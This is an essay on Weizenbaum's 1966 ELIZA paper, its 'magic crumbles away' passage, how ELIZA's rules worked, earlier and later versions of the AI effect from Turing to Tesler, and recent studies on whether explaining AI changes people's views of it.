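# Weizenbaum's "its magic crumbles away" and the AI effect

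## What did Weizenbaum write in 1966, and what was the passage for?

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist who in 1966 taught in the electrical engineering department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He fled Nazi Germany with his parents at thirteen, studied mathematics in Detroit and then worked for General Electric on a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) reports that a programming system he wrote there led to the offer of an MIT post in 1963. His best-known work is ELIZA, a program that converses in English with a person through a typewriter linked to the computer. ELIZA takes its keywords and rules from a replaceable list called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly repeats the patient's words as questions.

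The ELIZA effect, named after Weizenbaum's program, is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling that it does not have. The AI effect is the opposite tendency, to stop counting a task or program as intelligent once a machine does the task or people know how the program works. One person can show both, first giving a machine too much credit and then taking it back. Weizenbaum used neither term in 1966, but his paper on ELIZA opens by describing such a person, and readers often take that paragraph for an early statement of the AI effect.

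### The opening paragraph

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in January 1966. It begins with a saying: "It is said that to explain is to explain away." To explain something away is to give an explanation that removes the reason for believing in it. For example, loose pipes that knock at night explain away the ghost in the attic. But an account of how the heart pumps blood leaves everyone believing in hearts, so the saying is false as a general rule. Weizenbaum does not defend it as one. He reports it and adds that it holds nowhere so well as in programming, especially in artificial intelligence and "heuristic programming", the name at the time for writing programs that use rules of thumb that usually work but are not guaranteed to.

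The rest of the paragraph describes how an observer's opinion of a program changes. At first, the machine behaves in ways that "dazzle even the most experienced observer". Once someone explains the program's workings "in language sufficiently plain to induce understanding", "its magic crumbles away" and it "stands revealed as a mere collection of procedures", each easy to follow. The observer thinks, "I could have written that", and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curios, "fit to be discussed only with people less enlightened than he".

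These steps differ more than they appear to in the passage. The program is a collection of procedures, and it was one even while the observer was still impressed by it. "I could have written that" is a thought about himself. Moving the program off the shelf marked "intelligent" is a judgment that follows from the other two steps only if nothing the observer could have written deserves to be called intelligent. Weizenbaum neither states that premise nor argues for it.

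Few people in 1966 could truthfully have said of any program that they could have written it, so the observer is a programmer, probably a colleague of Weizenbaum's. The general public appears only at the end, as the less enlightened people with whom he might discuss his curio. He also moves only one program between the shelves. Nothing in the paragraph implies that he now thinks less of conversation as a sign of intelligence, so it describes only the part of the AI effect that comes from knowing how a program works.

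### The stated purpose

Weizenbaum wanted readers to re-evaluate his own program in the way the paragraph describes. In the next two sentences, he writes that "the object of this paper is to cause just such a re-evaluation" and that "few programs ever needed it more." The paragraph is therefore not a complaint about people who never give machines their due, though it can read like one when quoted alone.

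Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, infers from that last sentence that Weizenbaum had already watched people confide in ELIZA. The inference is reasonable, and a later page of the 1966 paper supports it more firmly by reporting that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. On the same page, Weizenbaum explains why this concerned him. He argues that people increasingly make important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever reads the output has to judge how far to believe it. ELIZA shows "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and perhaps also of sound judgement, he writes, warning that "a certain danger lurks there".

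It is less certain that Weizenbaum wrote the program for the same purpose as the paper. *If software is narrative* (2018), a history of the stories people have told about ELIZA, says he built it to deceive users so that they would learn from discovering the deception. Shrager thinks he built it as a platform for experiments on how people interpret what a machine types. The sentence about the "object of this paper" doesn't settle which is right, because it is about the written explanation, not the program. Shrager's view has some support from the paper's title, which calls ELIZA a program "For the Study of Natural Language Communication", and from the experiments Weizenbaum sketches in the discussion.

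### The explanation

Most of the paper explains how ELIZA works, and the opening claim is easier to judge after reading some of that explanation. The paper first presents a sample conversation. A woman tells ELIZA that her boyfriend made her come here, then talks about her unhappiness, her mother and her father, who is afraid of everybody. When she types the single word "Bullies", the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. A reader could easily believe that something had been listening and had just made a connection.

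Weizenbaum uses a plainer sentence, "You are very helpful", to show how the program produces its replies. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. (The largest dictionary he had tried held about fifty.) Keywords can be ranked, so that in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" can outrank "I" and lead the program to ask who in particular the speaker has in mind. Here "you" is the only keyword. As it reads, the program replaces "you" with "I", as it always does, so that the reply will refer to the speaker. It changes nothing else, which leaves "I are very helpful".

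Each keyword brings with it a list of decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. The program tries them in order. The first one for "you" is (0 I remind you of 0), where a zero stands for any number of words, including none. The sentence does not contain "I remind you of", so the rule fails. The next is (0 I are 0). This one matches, and it cuts the sentence into four parts:

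| Part | Piece of the pattern | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (empty) |
| 2 | I | I |
| 3 | are | are |
| 4 | 0 | very helpful |

The pattern has reassembly rules, which are templates for a reply. The first is (What makes you think I am 4). The program replaces the 4 with the fourth part and types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The bad grammar of "I are" never reaches the user, because the ready-made phrase already contains "I am". The program ignores the meaning of "very helpful" and would have handled "very purple" the same way. It then marks the recipe as used and takes the next one when the pattern matches again. With the script printed at the end of the paper, a person who typed the sentence again would get "Does it please you to believe I am very helpful". After four recipes the list starts over.

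The program answered "Bullies" with a sentence it had stored earlier. When the woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here", the highest-ranking keyword was "my", for which the script has a special list of four stock phrases. The program picked one at random, fitted her words into it and stored the result. "Bullies" contains no keyword, so the program had nothing to transform and typed the stored sentence instead, leaving the reader to connect the bullies with the boyfriend.

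There is good evidence for this account. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of the program, recovered from a printout, on an emulated computer of the period. They gave it the published script, with misprints corrected, and the woman's lines. It reproduced the published conversation except in two places that required a feature the early version lacked.

Weizenbaum's account is incomplete, however. He says that a stored sentence comes out only when "a certain counting mechanism is in a particular state", but Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who have studied the recovered code, point out that he never fully explained the mechanism in print. They also object to the popular picture of ELIZA as a simple pattern-matching therapist, since DOCTOR was only one script for a general system that Weizenbaum kept extending. The recovered program, with its supporting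 functions, runs to about 2,600 lines. An explanation plain enough to "induce understanding" had to leave a lot out, so a reader who thinks "I could have written that" is thinking of a simplified version of the program.

Some readers wrote their own versions of ELIZA. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a research firm near MIT, read the paper and said, as Lane and colleagues quote him, "I bet I could write something to do that." He had a version working soon afterwards. Weizenbaum's observer has the same thought, in almost the same words, and dismisses the program as a curio, but Cosell found it "way cool", and his colleagues all played with it. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, rebuilt ELIZA in a spreadsheet and had students write rules for a script that imitates a research adviser. Neither case shows whether anyone thought ELIZA intelligent before or after, but both show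 that people can understand a program well enough to copy it without feeling the small contempt that the 1966 paragraph describes.

### The closing paragraph and the tone

Weizenbaum returns to magic in his last paragraph, just after comparing ELIZA to what the computer scientist Saul Gorn called a translating processor. Such a program turns expressions of one language into expressions of another by their form alone, while people supply the meanings. In ELIZA's case both languages are English. Weizenbaum says the comparison should "further rob ELIZA of the aura of magic", which he attributes partly to the psychological subject matter.

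Weizenbaum explains that last remark earlier in the paper. He chose the psychiatric interview because a therapist may "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. The setting therefore hides ELIZA's lack of knowledge about the world, and comparing the program with a translator removes that setting. Weizenbaum calls this seeing the program "in the coldest possible light".

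The paper begins and ends with the same intention, which is hardly in dispute. Its tone is less clear. "Less enlightened than he" sounds like mockery, and the joke appears to be on the observer. He has just seen through the trick, but he keeps the program as a curio so that he can enjoy its effect on people who have not. Yet Weizenbaum says he wants his own readers to change their minds in the same way.

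The two are consistent if Weizenbaum is mocking the observer's vanity and not his conclusion. Weizenbaum published the trick in a journal instead of saving it for the uninitiated, which fits this reading. So does a remark he made decades later. In an interview that Berry quotes, he said he had explained an earlier game-playing program "well enough that anybody could write that program", and had done the same with ELIZA. The wording also allows Shrager's reading, in which the paragraph is a milder repeat of a complaint from 1962 that the makers of "intelligent" programs set out to fool people. On that reading, the target is the programmer who dazzles, and the observer is criticized only lightly.

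Weizenbaum also does not say whether the observer is right to reclassify a program as a curio once he understands how it works. He argues separately that ELIZA cannot draw conclusions from what people tell it, but the observer in the opening paragraph has only found the procedures easy to follow. Weizenbaum hopes for a later ELIZA that would build up a picture of the person it talks to. If a man said that he was not married and later spoke of his wife, it would infer that he was perhaps widowed or divorced. That program would also consist of procedures, and someone could presumably explain each of them in plain language. By the reasoning of the opening paragraph, it would then count as a curio too, even though Weizenbaum expected it to make "an interesting and even useful conversational partner".

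## Who said it before him, and how do Tesler's and McCorduck's versions differ?

Weizenbaum did not present his opening observation as new. In 1966 he introduced it with "It is said", and in a 1962 article he had credited it to the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky. The British mathematician Alan Turing had written much the same thing in 1948.

### Turing and the man who knows the rules

Turing's remark comes from *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the British government's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", he says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our "state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person may therefore call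 an object intelligent while another, who has "found out the rules of its behaviour", does not.

Turing's remark about a plan means that unpredictability alone doesn't make a machine seem intelligent. A machine that acts at random is hard to predict, but nobody is tempted to think it clever. The observer has to see some order in the behaviour without being able to say where it comes from.

Turing next describes an experiment that Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, treats as the first version of the Turing test. It needs three men and a "paper machine", a set of written rules for playing chess that a person carries out by hand. A and C are poor chess players, and B works the paper machine. C plays from another room, against either A or the machine, and may find it "quite difficult to tell which he is playing". Turing says he had tried something like this. C sees only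 the moves, while B carries out every rule himself, so their positions resemble those of the two men in the preceding paragraph. Turing does not report what B thought of the machine's play.

Turing compares two people at one time, whereas Weizenbaum describes one person who changes his mind after hearing an explanation. Turing also leaves out the contempt of Weizenbaum's observer, who puts the program away among the curios once he understands it.

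Scholars disagree about which of the two men Turing thought was right. On Proudfoot's reading, our response to a thing is part of what makes it intelligent, so neither man can be wrong about a fact that exists apart from observers. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, thinks Turing regarded experts as biased and expected them to explain away machine intelligence, which would help explain why he later wanted judges who were not experts on machines. But "temptation" and "imagine" are odd words to choose if the man who gives in to the temptation is the one who sees clearly. The 1948 passage by itself doesn't support either reading very strongly.

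The report was still unpublished when Turing died in 1954, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes. It first came out in 1968, so Weizenbaum could not have read it in print before writing about ELIZA.

Turing put a similar idea before the public in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC broadcast it on 14 and 23 January 1952. The BBC estimated that about 100,000 people heard it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", and joked that if he had to, he could say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head.

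Later in the discussion, Turing came close to defining thinking. He said that once people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they stop regarding the process as thinking and see it as drudgery. One might therefore be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we do not understand. Building a thinking machine would then mean building one that does interesting things without our really understanding how. Jefferson took him to mean that we do not know how the brain is wired, but Turing said he did not mean that. People knew how their computers were wired and were still surprised by them, because predicting everything a machine would do was too much trouble.

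In the same broadcast Turing described people who admit that a machine could do such things and then add, "but I wouldn't call it thinking". For them it is enough that a machine could do the thing, without any explanation of how it works. So by 1952 Turing had described two reasons people stop calling something thinking, that they understand how it is done and that a machine can do it, but he did not separate them.

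### Minsky on wonder and respect

Minsky discussed the question in *Some Methods of Artificial Intelligence and Heuristic Programming*, a paper for a National Physical Laboratory symposium in November 1958. (The proceedings came out in 1959, so both dates are in use.) He wrote that our wonder at a performance lasts until an "explanation" removes it, and that once someone has mechanized a performance, we have to stop calling it creative.

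Minsky called this removal reasonable. It makes sense if "creative" is partly a word for things nobody knows a method for doing. Finding a method then takes a performance off the list, just as solving a mystery takes it off the list of mysteries. The same defence is harder to make for "intelligent", because people call a good chess player intelligent even when they could list the principles he follows.

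Near the beginning of *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field published in January 1961, Minsky warns that there is "no generally accepted theory" of intelligence. At the end he suggests that the word refers to little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compares it with "depth" in mathematics, since a theorem can seem trivial once somebody really understands its proof.

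The survey gives an example of how this could happen with a program. Hill-climbing is a search method in which a program makes a small change, keeps it if the result improves, and then tries another. Minsky doubts that this simple method could ever produce general intelligence alone. But he adds that steady hill-climbing at one level of a system may sometimes look like a sudden jump of "insight" at another. An observer would then see insight or a dull routine depending on which level he was looking at.

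Minsky wrote that the feeling of mystery about the human mind may also weaken when we finally understand its structure and program. He did not conclude that computers cannot think. In his 1966 paragraph, Weizenbaum does not ask what his observer would find if he looked into a person in the same way.

### What Weizenbaum took from Minsky

Weizenbaum (1962) drew on Minsky in *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, published in the trade magazine *Datamation* in February 1962. He reports that Minsky had suggested "in a number of talks" that an activity will seem somehow intelligent to an observer who cannot understand how it produces its results. When the observer begins to understand, he often feels that he has been "fooled a little" and calls the behaviour "merely mechanical" or "algorithmic". The article then describes a simple strategy for gomoku, a board game in which the players try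 to get five pieces in a row. Weizenbaum designed the strategy, and a colleague, R. C. Shepardson, wrote the program.

Weizenbaum drew his own conclusion from Minsky's remark. He reasoned that if a program seems intelligent only while people fail to understand it, anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". This does not quite follow, because Minsky was describing how observers react. A programmer may simply want a program that wins at checkers or proves a theorem, and the impression of intelligence may be a by-product. The inference works better when the programmer cares mainly about the impression the program makes, and Weizenbaum was pleased that his gomoku player created "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

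He then proposed, half in jest, measuring the author's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. Suppose one program fools 90 out of 100 observers for ten minutes, and another fools only 30 out of 100, but for two hours. The first scores 0.9 × 10, or 9, and the second scores 0.3 × 120, or 36. The second program scores four times as high despite fooling a third as many people, and neither score depends on how well the program plays.

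By this measure, publishing an explanation of a program lowers its score, because people who read it first will not be fooled for long. He wrote that the programs that "obviously have the highest IQ's" are those so complex that their own programmers lose track of them, either because the programs learn or because the programmers document them badly. In 1966, Weizenbaum set out to lower ELIZA's score by explaining how it worked.

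Turing had considered the same case seriously in 1950, when he proposed a machine that would learn from a teacher and expected the teacher to be "largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. He did not count this against the machine. Weizenbaum turned the author's ignorance into a joke about poor documentation, but both men were describing a case in which even the person best placed to explain a program away cannot do so.

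Shrager, who reprints the 1962 opening at length, calls it a caustic screed. The 1966 version is milder, and the paragraph no longer names Minsky. The observer in 1962 felt fooled, while the one in 1966 feels superior because he thinks he could have written the program himself. The 1966 version also adds the shelves, which make his change of opinion look like a change of category, something the 1962 article had only implied with its "merely mechanical".

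### Tesler's theorem and its misquotation

The best-known later version, by the American computer scientist Larry Tesler, leaves out explanation. Tesler helped to develop the Gypsy text editor at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He dates his "theorem" to about 1970 in a list of his adages in his *CV*. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but according to Tesler, he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

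The popular wording changes Tesler's remark about intelligence into one about a field of research. It can be read as a harmless description of how researchers choose problems, since they naturally work on what nobody has managed yet. But if intelligence is whatever machines have not done, as Tesler's own wording has it, then no machine can ever show any, and people lose some of theirs each time a machine learns to do something new. For example, a clerk adding numbers would have stopped using intelligence once the first calculating machine could add them.

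Tesler attributed this view to people who "define humanity partly by our allegedly unique intelligence" and who must therefore find another name for whatever a machine can do. He did not hold it himself. He added that these people treat animals the same way, which separates his account from Weizenbaum's. Few people who watch a crow solve a puzzle could explain how it does so. If they still refuse to call it intelligent, they are protecting the idea that intelligence is uniquely human, rather than reacting to an explanation as in Weizenbaum's account.

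The misquotation spread through *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book on minds and formal systems by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He credits the theorem to Tesler but prints it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". His commentary is closer to what Tesler says he meant. Hofstadter writes that once someone has programmed a mental function, people soon stop considering it an essential part of "real thinking", and the core of intelligence always seems to lie in the next thing that nobody has programmed. Tesler's correction came long afterward, and the 1970 date comes from his memory, so Hofstadter's book remains the early printed source.

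### McCorduck, Brooks and the name

Pamela McCorduck, an American writer who interviewed many of the field's founders, gave two different accounts in her history *Machines Who Think*. In the better-known one, every time somebody figured out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". This remark is in the body of the book, which was first published in 1979. It resembles Tesler's theorem, but Tesler describes people who give up a view of intelligence they used to hold, while McCorduck's critics may never have believed that checkers required thought.

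In her other account, McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which successful AI programs were soon absorbed into whatever line of work had a use for them, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they had not solved. She almost certainly added this passage in the 2004 edition, where it appears ten pages before a discussion of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after the original book was published.

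In the "odd paradox," the field of AI loses credit because its products go by other names. A bank may think highly of an AI technique it uses to detect fraud but classify it as fraud detection. This can happen without anyone changing their opinion of anything, and regardless of whether users know how the product works or would call it intelligent.

In a March 2002 interview with *Wired*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, then head of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, complained that every time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical" and people say that it is just a computation. His remark is close to Weizenbaum's in saying that explanation removes the magic, but Brooks was talking about pieces of intelligence in general, whereas Weizenbaum was talking about one program.

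It is not clear who first called this the AI effect. Tesler says only that "others" have since given that name to what his theorem describes. Some people credit John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", but the remark usually attributed to him, that as soon as something works no one calls it AI any more, describes the effect without naming it.

### Where the versions part

The name now covers claims that differ both in what makes people withdraw the label and in what loses it.

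| Version | What triggers the withdrawal | What loses the label |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1948 | Finding out the rules of its behaviour | An object, in one observer's eyes |
| Minsky, 1958 | Explanation and mechanization | A kind of performance |
| Weizenbaum, 1966 | A plain explanation | One program |
| Tesler, about 1970 | A machine doing it | A task |
| McCorduck, 1979 | A machine doing it | A task |
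| Brooks, 2002 | Figuring out how it works | A piece of intelligence |
| McCorduck, 2004 | Absorption into ordinary software | A field's results |

These differences are easy to miss because explanation and achievement often arrived together. The people who first got a computer to play good checkers also published how it worked. But in 1966 Weizenbaum could explain ELIZA fully enough that it no longer seemed intelligent, even though it had not mastered conversation. Tesler's theorem therefore gave nobody a reason to stop regarding conversation as a sign of intelligence, and Turing's test kept its standing.

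Gonçalves writes that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now pass the Turing test, and that they learned language from patterns of use without hand-written rules. He asks who, before this, would have claimed that learning and using language require no intelligence. Tesler's theorem implies that many people will now start to claim it. Weizenbaum's paragraph implies that a model will keep its magic until somebody explains its answers so plainly that an observer thinks he could have written it, which is hard to do for a model with billions of learned numbers. McCorduck's 2004 account implies that the "AI" label will fade as the models disappear into ordinary products, though for now companies are eager to print it on theirs.

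Gonçalves defines the AI effect as reclassifying a task once a machine succeeds at it. He calls it the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect and relates it to Turing's 1948 passage, which is about knowing the rules. He cites the ELIZA paper for Weizenbaum's description of his experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test", but does not mention the paper's opening paragraph. Shrager quotes that paragraph but does not connect it with the AI effect.

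None of this shows that the later versions came from the 1966 paragraph. Tesler names no predecessor in his note on the theorem. Brooks worked at Weizenbaum's old university and also spoke of magic, but people often use that word for things they cannot explain. In these remarks, the only explicit credits are Weizenbaum's to Minsky and Hofstadter's to Tesler.

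## Does explaining a program stop people from thinking it intelligent?

Weizenbaum's opening paragraph can be read as a prediction that people who think a program intelligent will stop thinking so once they hear a plain account of how it works. To test this directly, an experimenter would explain the program to some people and not to others, then ask both groups what they think of it. Near the end of the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum called for two other experiments, neither of which involved telling anyone about ELIZA's keywords and rules. In one, the subjects would believe that a person in another room was typing the replies, and the experimenter would make ELIZA's answers steadily worse to see when they stopped believing it. In the other, the subjects would know they were talking to a machine, and Weizenbaum wanted to learn what the conversation led them to believe about it.

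### ELIZA's users

The surviving evidence about ELIZA's first users is mostly anecdotal. The subjects who were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human had not yet accepted that it was a program, so their reactions can't show how an explanation of the program would have affected them.

The better-known story is about Weizenbaum's secretary. People usually cite it from his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but he had already told it in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, a paper published in August 1967. According to the paper, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to talk with it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

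Weizenbaum told the story about his secretary in 1967 to show how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding, but by 1976 it alarmed him. Berry and Ciston (2024), who have tried to identify the secretary, quote the conclusion in his 1976 book that very short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used ELIZA, but this one remark, which he reported himself, is weak evidence that she thought the program intelligent. He doesn't record what she typed or whether she thought ELIZA understood it. Berry and Ciston at first wondered whether she was a composite of several users, or even a running joke at MIT, though they have since become fairly sure of her name. She may also have just wanted privacy. Weizenbaum asked new users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem they might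 take to a psychiatrist, and anyone typing out such a problem might not want her employer reading over her shoulder. People can want the same privacy when writing a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them.

Even if taken at face value, the story does not contradict the 1966 paragraph. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, but that is different from knowing how it worked, and watching Weizenbaum type for months probably taught her little about its decomposition rules. People can also respond socially to a thing without thinking it intelligent, as they do when they plead with a car that will not start.

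A remark from the same pages of the 1976 book is harder to reconcile with the prediction. Weizenbaum says he knew from long experience that many programmers form strong emotional ties to their computers, often after only short exposure. Programmers are the people most able to think "I could have written that", but this evidently did not stop many of them from becoming attached. However, this remark is also about attachment, and Weizenbaum does not say that the programmers thought their computers intelligent.

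The psychiatrists are another ambiguous case. In a 1972 interview with McCorduck, which Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum called many of those around Cambridge "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use. They may have thought it understood patients, or that a stupid program could be useful. Weizenbaum does not say in the interview how much they knew about how it worked.

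### What Weizenbaum thought a year later

Weizenbaum is himself a difficult case for his prediction. He knew ELIZA's procedures better than anyone, yet in 1967 he was willing to say that some of its successors understood what people told them.

Weizenbaum argues that to be certain another person has understood you, you would have to share that person's entire life experience, so there can be "no absolutely reliable test of understanding" even between humans. People still understand each other well enough for what they are trying to do, and he proposes to judge machines by the same lower standard. In practice, we feel understood when our partner asks relevant questions and then answers ours or solves our problem.

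Weizenbaum's example is a new version of ELIZA that could calculate. The user tells it that the area of a sphere is pi times the square of the diameter, and that the diameter of an object is twice its radius. The user then says that a ball has a radius of 10 and asks for its area. The program has no entry for balls, so it asks whether to treat the ball as a circle, and the user says no. It then asks whether to treat it as a sphere and an object, and the user says yes. The program doubles the radius to get 20, squares that to get 400, multiplies by pi and types 1256.6359. Later the user tells the program that a globe is a sphere and that a sphere is an object before asking about a globe, and it answers without asking any questions.

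A programmer could follow each of these steps about as easily as those of the original ELIZA. By the reasoning of the 1966 paragraph, the calculating program is therefore a curio, yet Weizenbaum writes that programs like it "understood what they were being told". In the same paper he says that any continuity a reader sees in the famous conversation about the boyfriend, apart from the last reply, is "entirely illusionary". He could explain both programs completely, but he credited only the new one with understanding, because the explanations showed that its script was designed to expose misunderstandings by asking questions, while the old program was built to hide them.

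Both papers also describe a second way that people can lose their good opinion of a program. A speaker makes generous assumptions about a conversational partner and finds excuses for odd replies. When the excuses become too strained, "the entire image may crumble", and the speaker decides that the partner is not so smart. Weizenbaum used the same verb for the program's magic, but here the image crumbles because the program has said too many silly things, without anyone explaining how it works. A study of explanation has to separate these two causes, because people who learn how a program works often see it fail at the same time.

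### People who know more about AI

Something can lose its charm without people thinking less of it. In 1967 Weizenbaum remarked that Chinese characters may look beautiful as long as we don't know what they spell, and that many people find anything said in French romantic because they don't understand it. In the 1966 paragraph, he treats losing charm and losing people's good opinion as the same thing.

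In one study from *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 1,006 American adults a 25-question test on AI, then asked them to rate seven statements from 1 to 7, including "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Each extra correct answer went with a rating about 0.09 points lower, so a person with eighteen correct answers would on average rate AI about 0.9 points less magical than a person with eight.

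A second study, with 1,000 people and a different 17-question test, found a steeper drop of 0.13 points per correct answer in how magical AI seemed. Participants also rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane. People who got five more answers right rated AI about 0.65 points less magical but 0.35 points more capable.

The first result is what Weizenbaum would have expected, and Tully and colleagues explain it much as he might have. A person who knows little about AI may think a program needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will find funny. Someone who knows more sees that it can do this by matching patterns, and stops marvelling at it. The second result fits his paragraph badly, because nothing in these figures suggests that people who know more about AI have a lower opinion of what it can do. Capability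 is not quite the same as intelligence, though, since a person might grant that a program can fly a plane and still call it a mere collection of procedures.

Both results are correlations. Tully and colleagues measured what people knew about AI rather than teaching them about it because, they say, it is hard to change someone's knowledge of AI much in a short time. Knowledge may make AI seem less magical, but people who find AI magical may also be less inclined to study it, or general schooling may affect both. In another of their studies, people who scored higher on the AI test also tended to score higher on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature (a correlation of 0.51).

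A smaller survey points in the opposite direction. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 people in South Korea how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus, a language model released in 2024, had subjective consciousness. They also scored, from 0 to 18, each person's knowledge of how such models learn, operate and help people. People who scored higher tended to think consciousness more likely, with a rank correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Frequent users also tended to think it more likely (0.31).

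If knowing how a program works stops people from believing it has a mind, the first correlation should have been negative. But the six knowledge questions used a rating scale, so they may have measured confidence or enthusiasm as much as knowledge. People who already suspect that a model is conscious may also read more about it. Consciousness is also a doubtful stand-in for intelligence. When Kang and colleagues had the same people rate 99 passages written by the model, many gave lower consciousness ratings to the passages that displayed more knowledge.

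### An experiment with an explanation

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came closer to testing the prediction. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults who had no background in computing and said they knew little about AI. They randomly assigned the participants to watch one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Everyone then rated language models from 1 to 7 on forty mental capacities, such as having intelligence, remembering things and feeling tired.

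The explanation was the machine video, whose narrator says that a language model only predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given "My favorite summer activity is going to the", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and picks one of the most likely, perhaps "beach".

This did not have the effect Weizenbaum described. Chen and colleagues report that neither the machine video nor the tool video shifted people's beliefs about the models' mental capacities. The companion video did, raising the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups combined. It raised ratings of emotional and cognitive capacities the most and did not affect ratings of physiological ones, such as feeling tired. The same pattern appeared nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities, which again included "having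 intelligence".

People who had watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). The video also made them more careful. In the second experiment, everyone answered factual questions using replies from an invented model called Theta, half of which contradicted themselves. Participants overall accepted a self-contradictory reply 62 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who had seen the machine video. The video apparently helped them judge answers without changing their minds about what had produced them.

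Seeing Theta's mistakes may have lowered people's opinion of the models, which a good explanation had not done. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who worked through the replies before rating the models gave them 5.41 for cognitive capacities, while those who rated the models first gave them 5.83. The tool group showed a similar difference. Across all four groups together, the difference was not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues had not fixed the method for this comparison in advance, so the result is only a hint.

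The null result may not count for much against Weizenbaum. Chen and colleagues planned the first experiment to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups, so they could have missed a much smaller fall. The machine video also compared the model to the viewer. Its narrator said that "attention", the mechanism that lets a model give different weights to earlier words, works in a similar way to "paying attention" to clues in a sentence. This makes the video an odd test of whether explanation stops people from seeing a program as like a person.

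On a more important survey question, participants rated how confident they were that they could learn simple programming of language models if someone trained them. The four groups did not differ reliably. This question is about as close as a questionnaire is likely to come to measuring "I could have written that", the thought that leads Weizenbaum's observer to stop considering a program intelligent. The viewers had heard a correct explanation in plain language, but it had not given them that thought.

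Longer lessons might do better. In an experiment described in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training. They reported higher AI literacy afterwards than a control group of 133, with average scores of 55.2 and 51.4, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. The experiment was about persuasion, and the gain in literacy doesn't show whether anyone thought the model less intelligent. But it suggests that researchers could now try to teach the explanation properly before asking for the ratings.

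Such a lesson may not last. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, recommends teaching people how AI systems produce their output, but warns that conversation encourages people to see human qualities even in systems that are recognisably not human. It cites the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's advice to step back from the conversation periodically and recall how the system works. This advice implies that users need repeated reminders, whereas Weizenbaum in 1966 described an observer for whom one explanation was enough.

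### "Each quite comprehensible"

Weizenbaum's observer sees the program as a collection of procedures, "each quite comprehensible", which goes further than hearing that ELIZA matches patterns. When ELIZA answers the word "Bullies" by bringing up the boyfriend, an observer can point to the sentence it had stored and the rule that stored it.

For a large language model, the plain explanation instead describes the training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the next word well, and the architecture, the general plan by which those numbers combine. A good programmer might truthfully say of the training program, "I could have written that", but nobody wrote the mechanisms that training produces, and nobody has yet explained most of them. If a language model brought up the boyfriend, it would be true that the model had predicted the next word, but that would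 be equally true of anything else it might have said.

Following ELIZA's procedures takes away the mystery because they do recognisable jobs, such as finding a keyword or turning "you" into "I". A language model also consists of steps anyone can follow, since nearly all of them are simple arithmetic, but a single multiplication inside a network does no such job. Someone who had checked a million of them would know no more about why the model mentioned the boyfriend.

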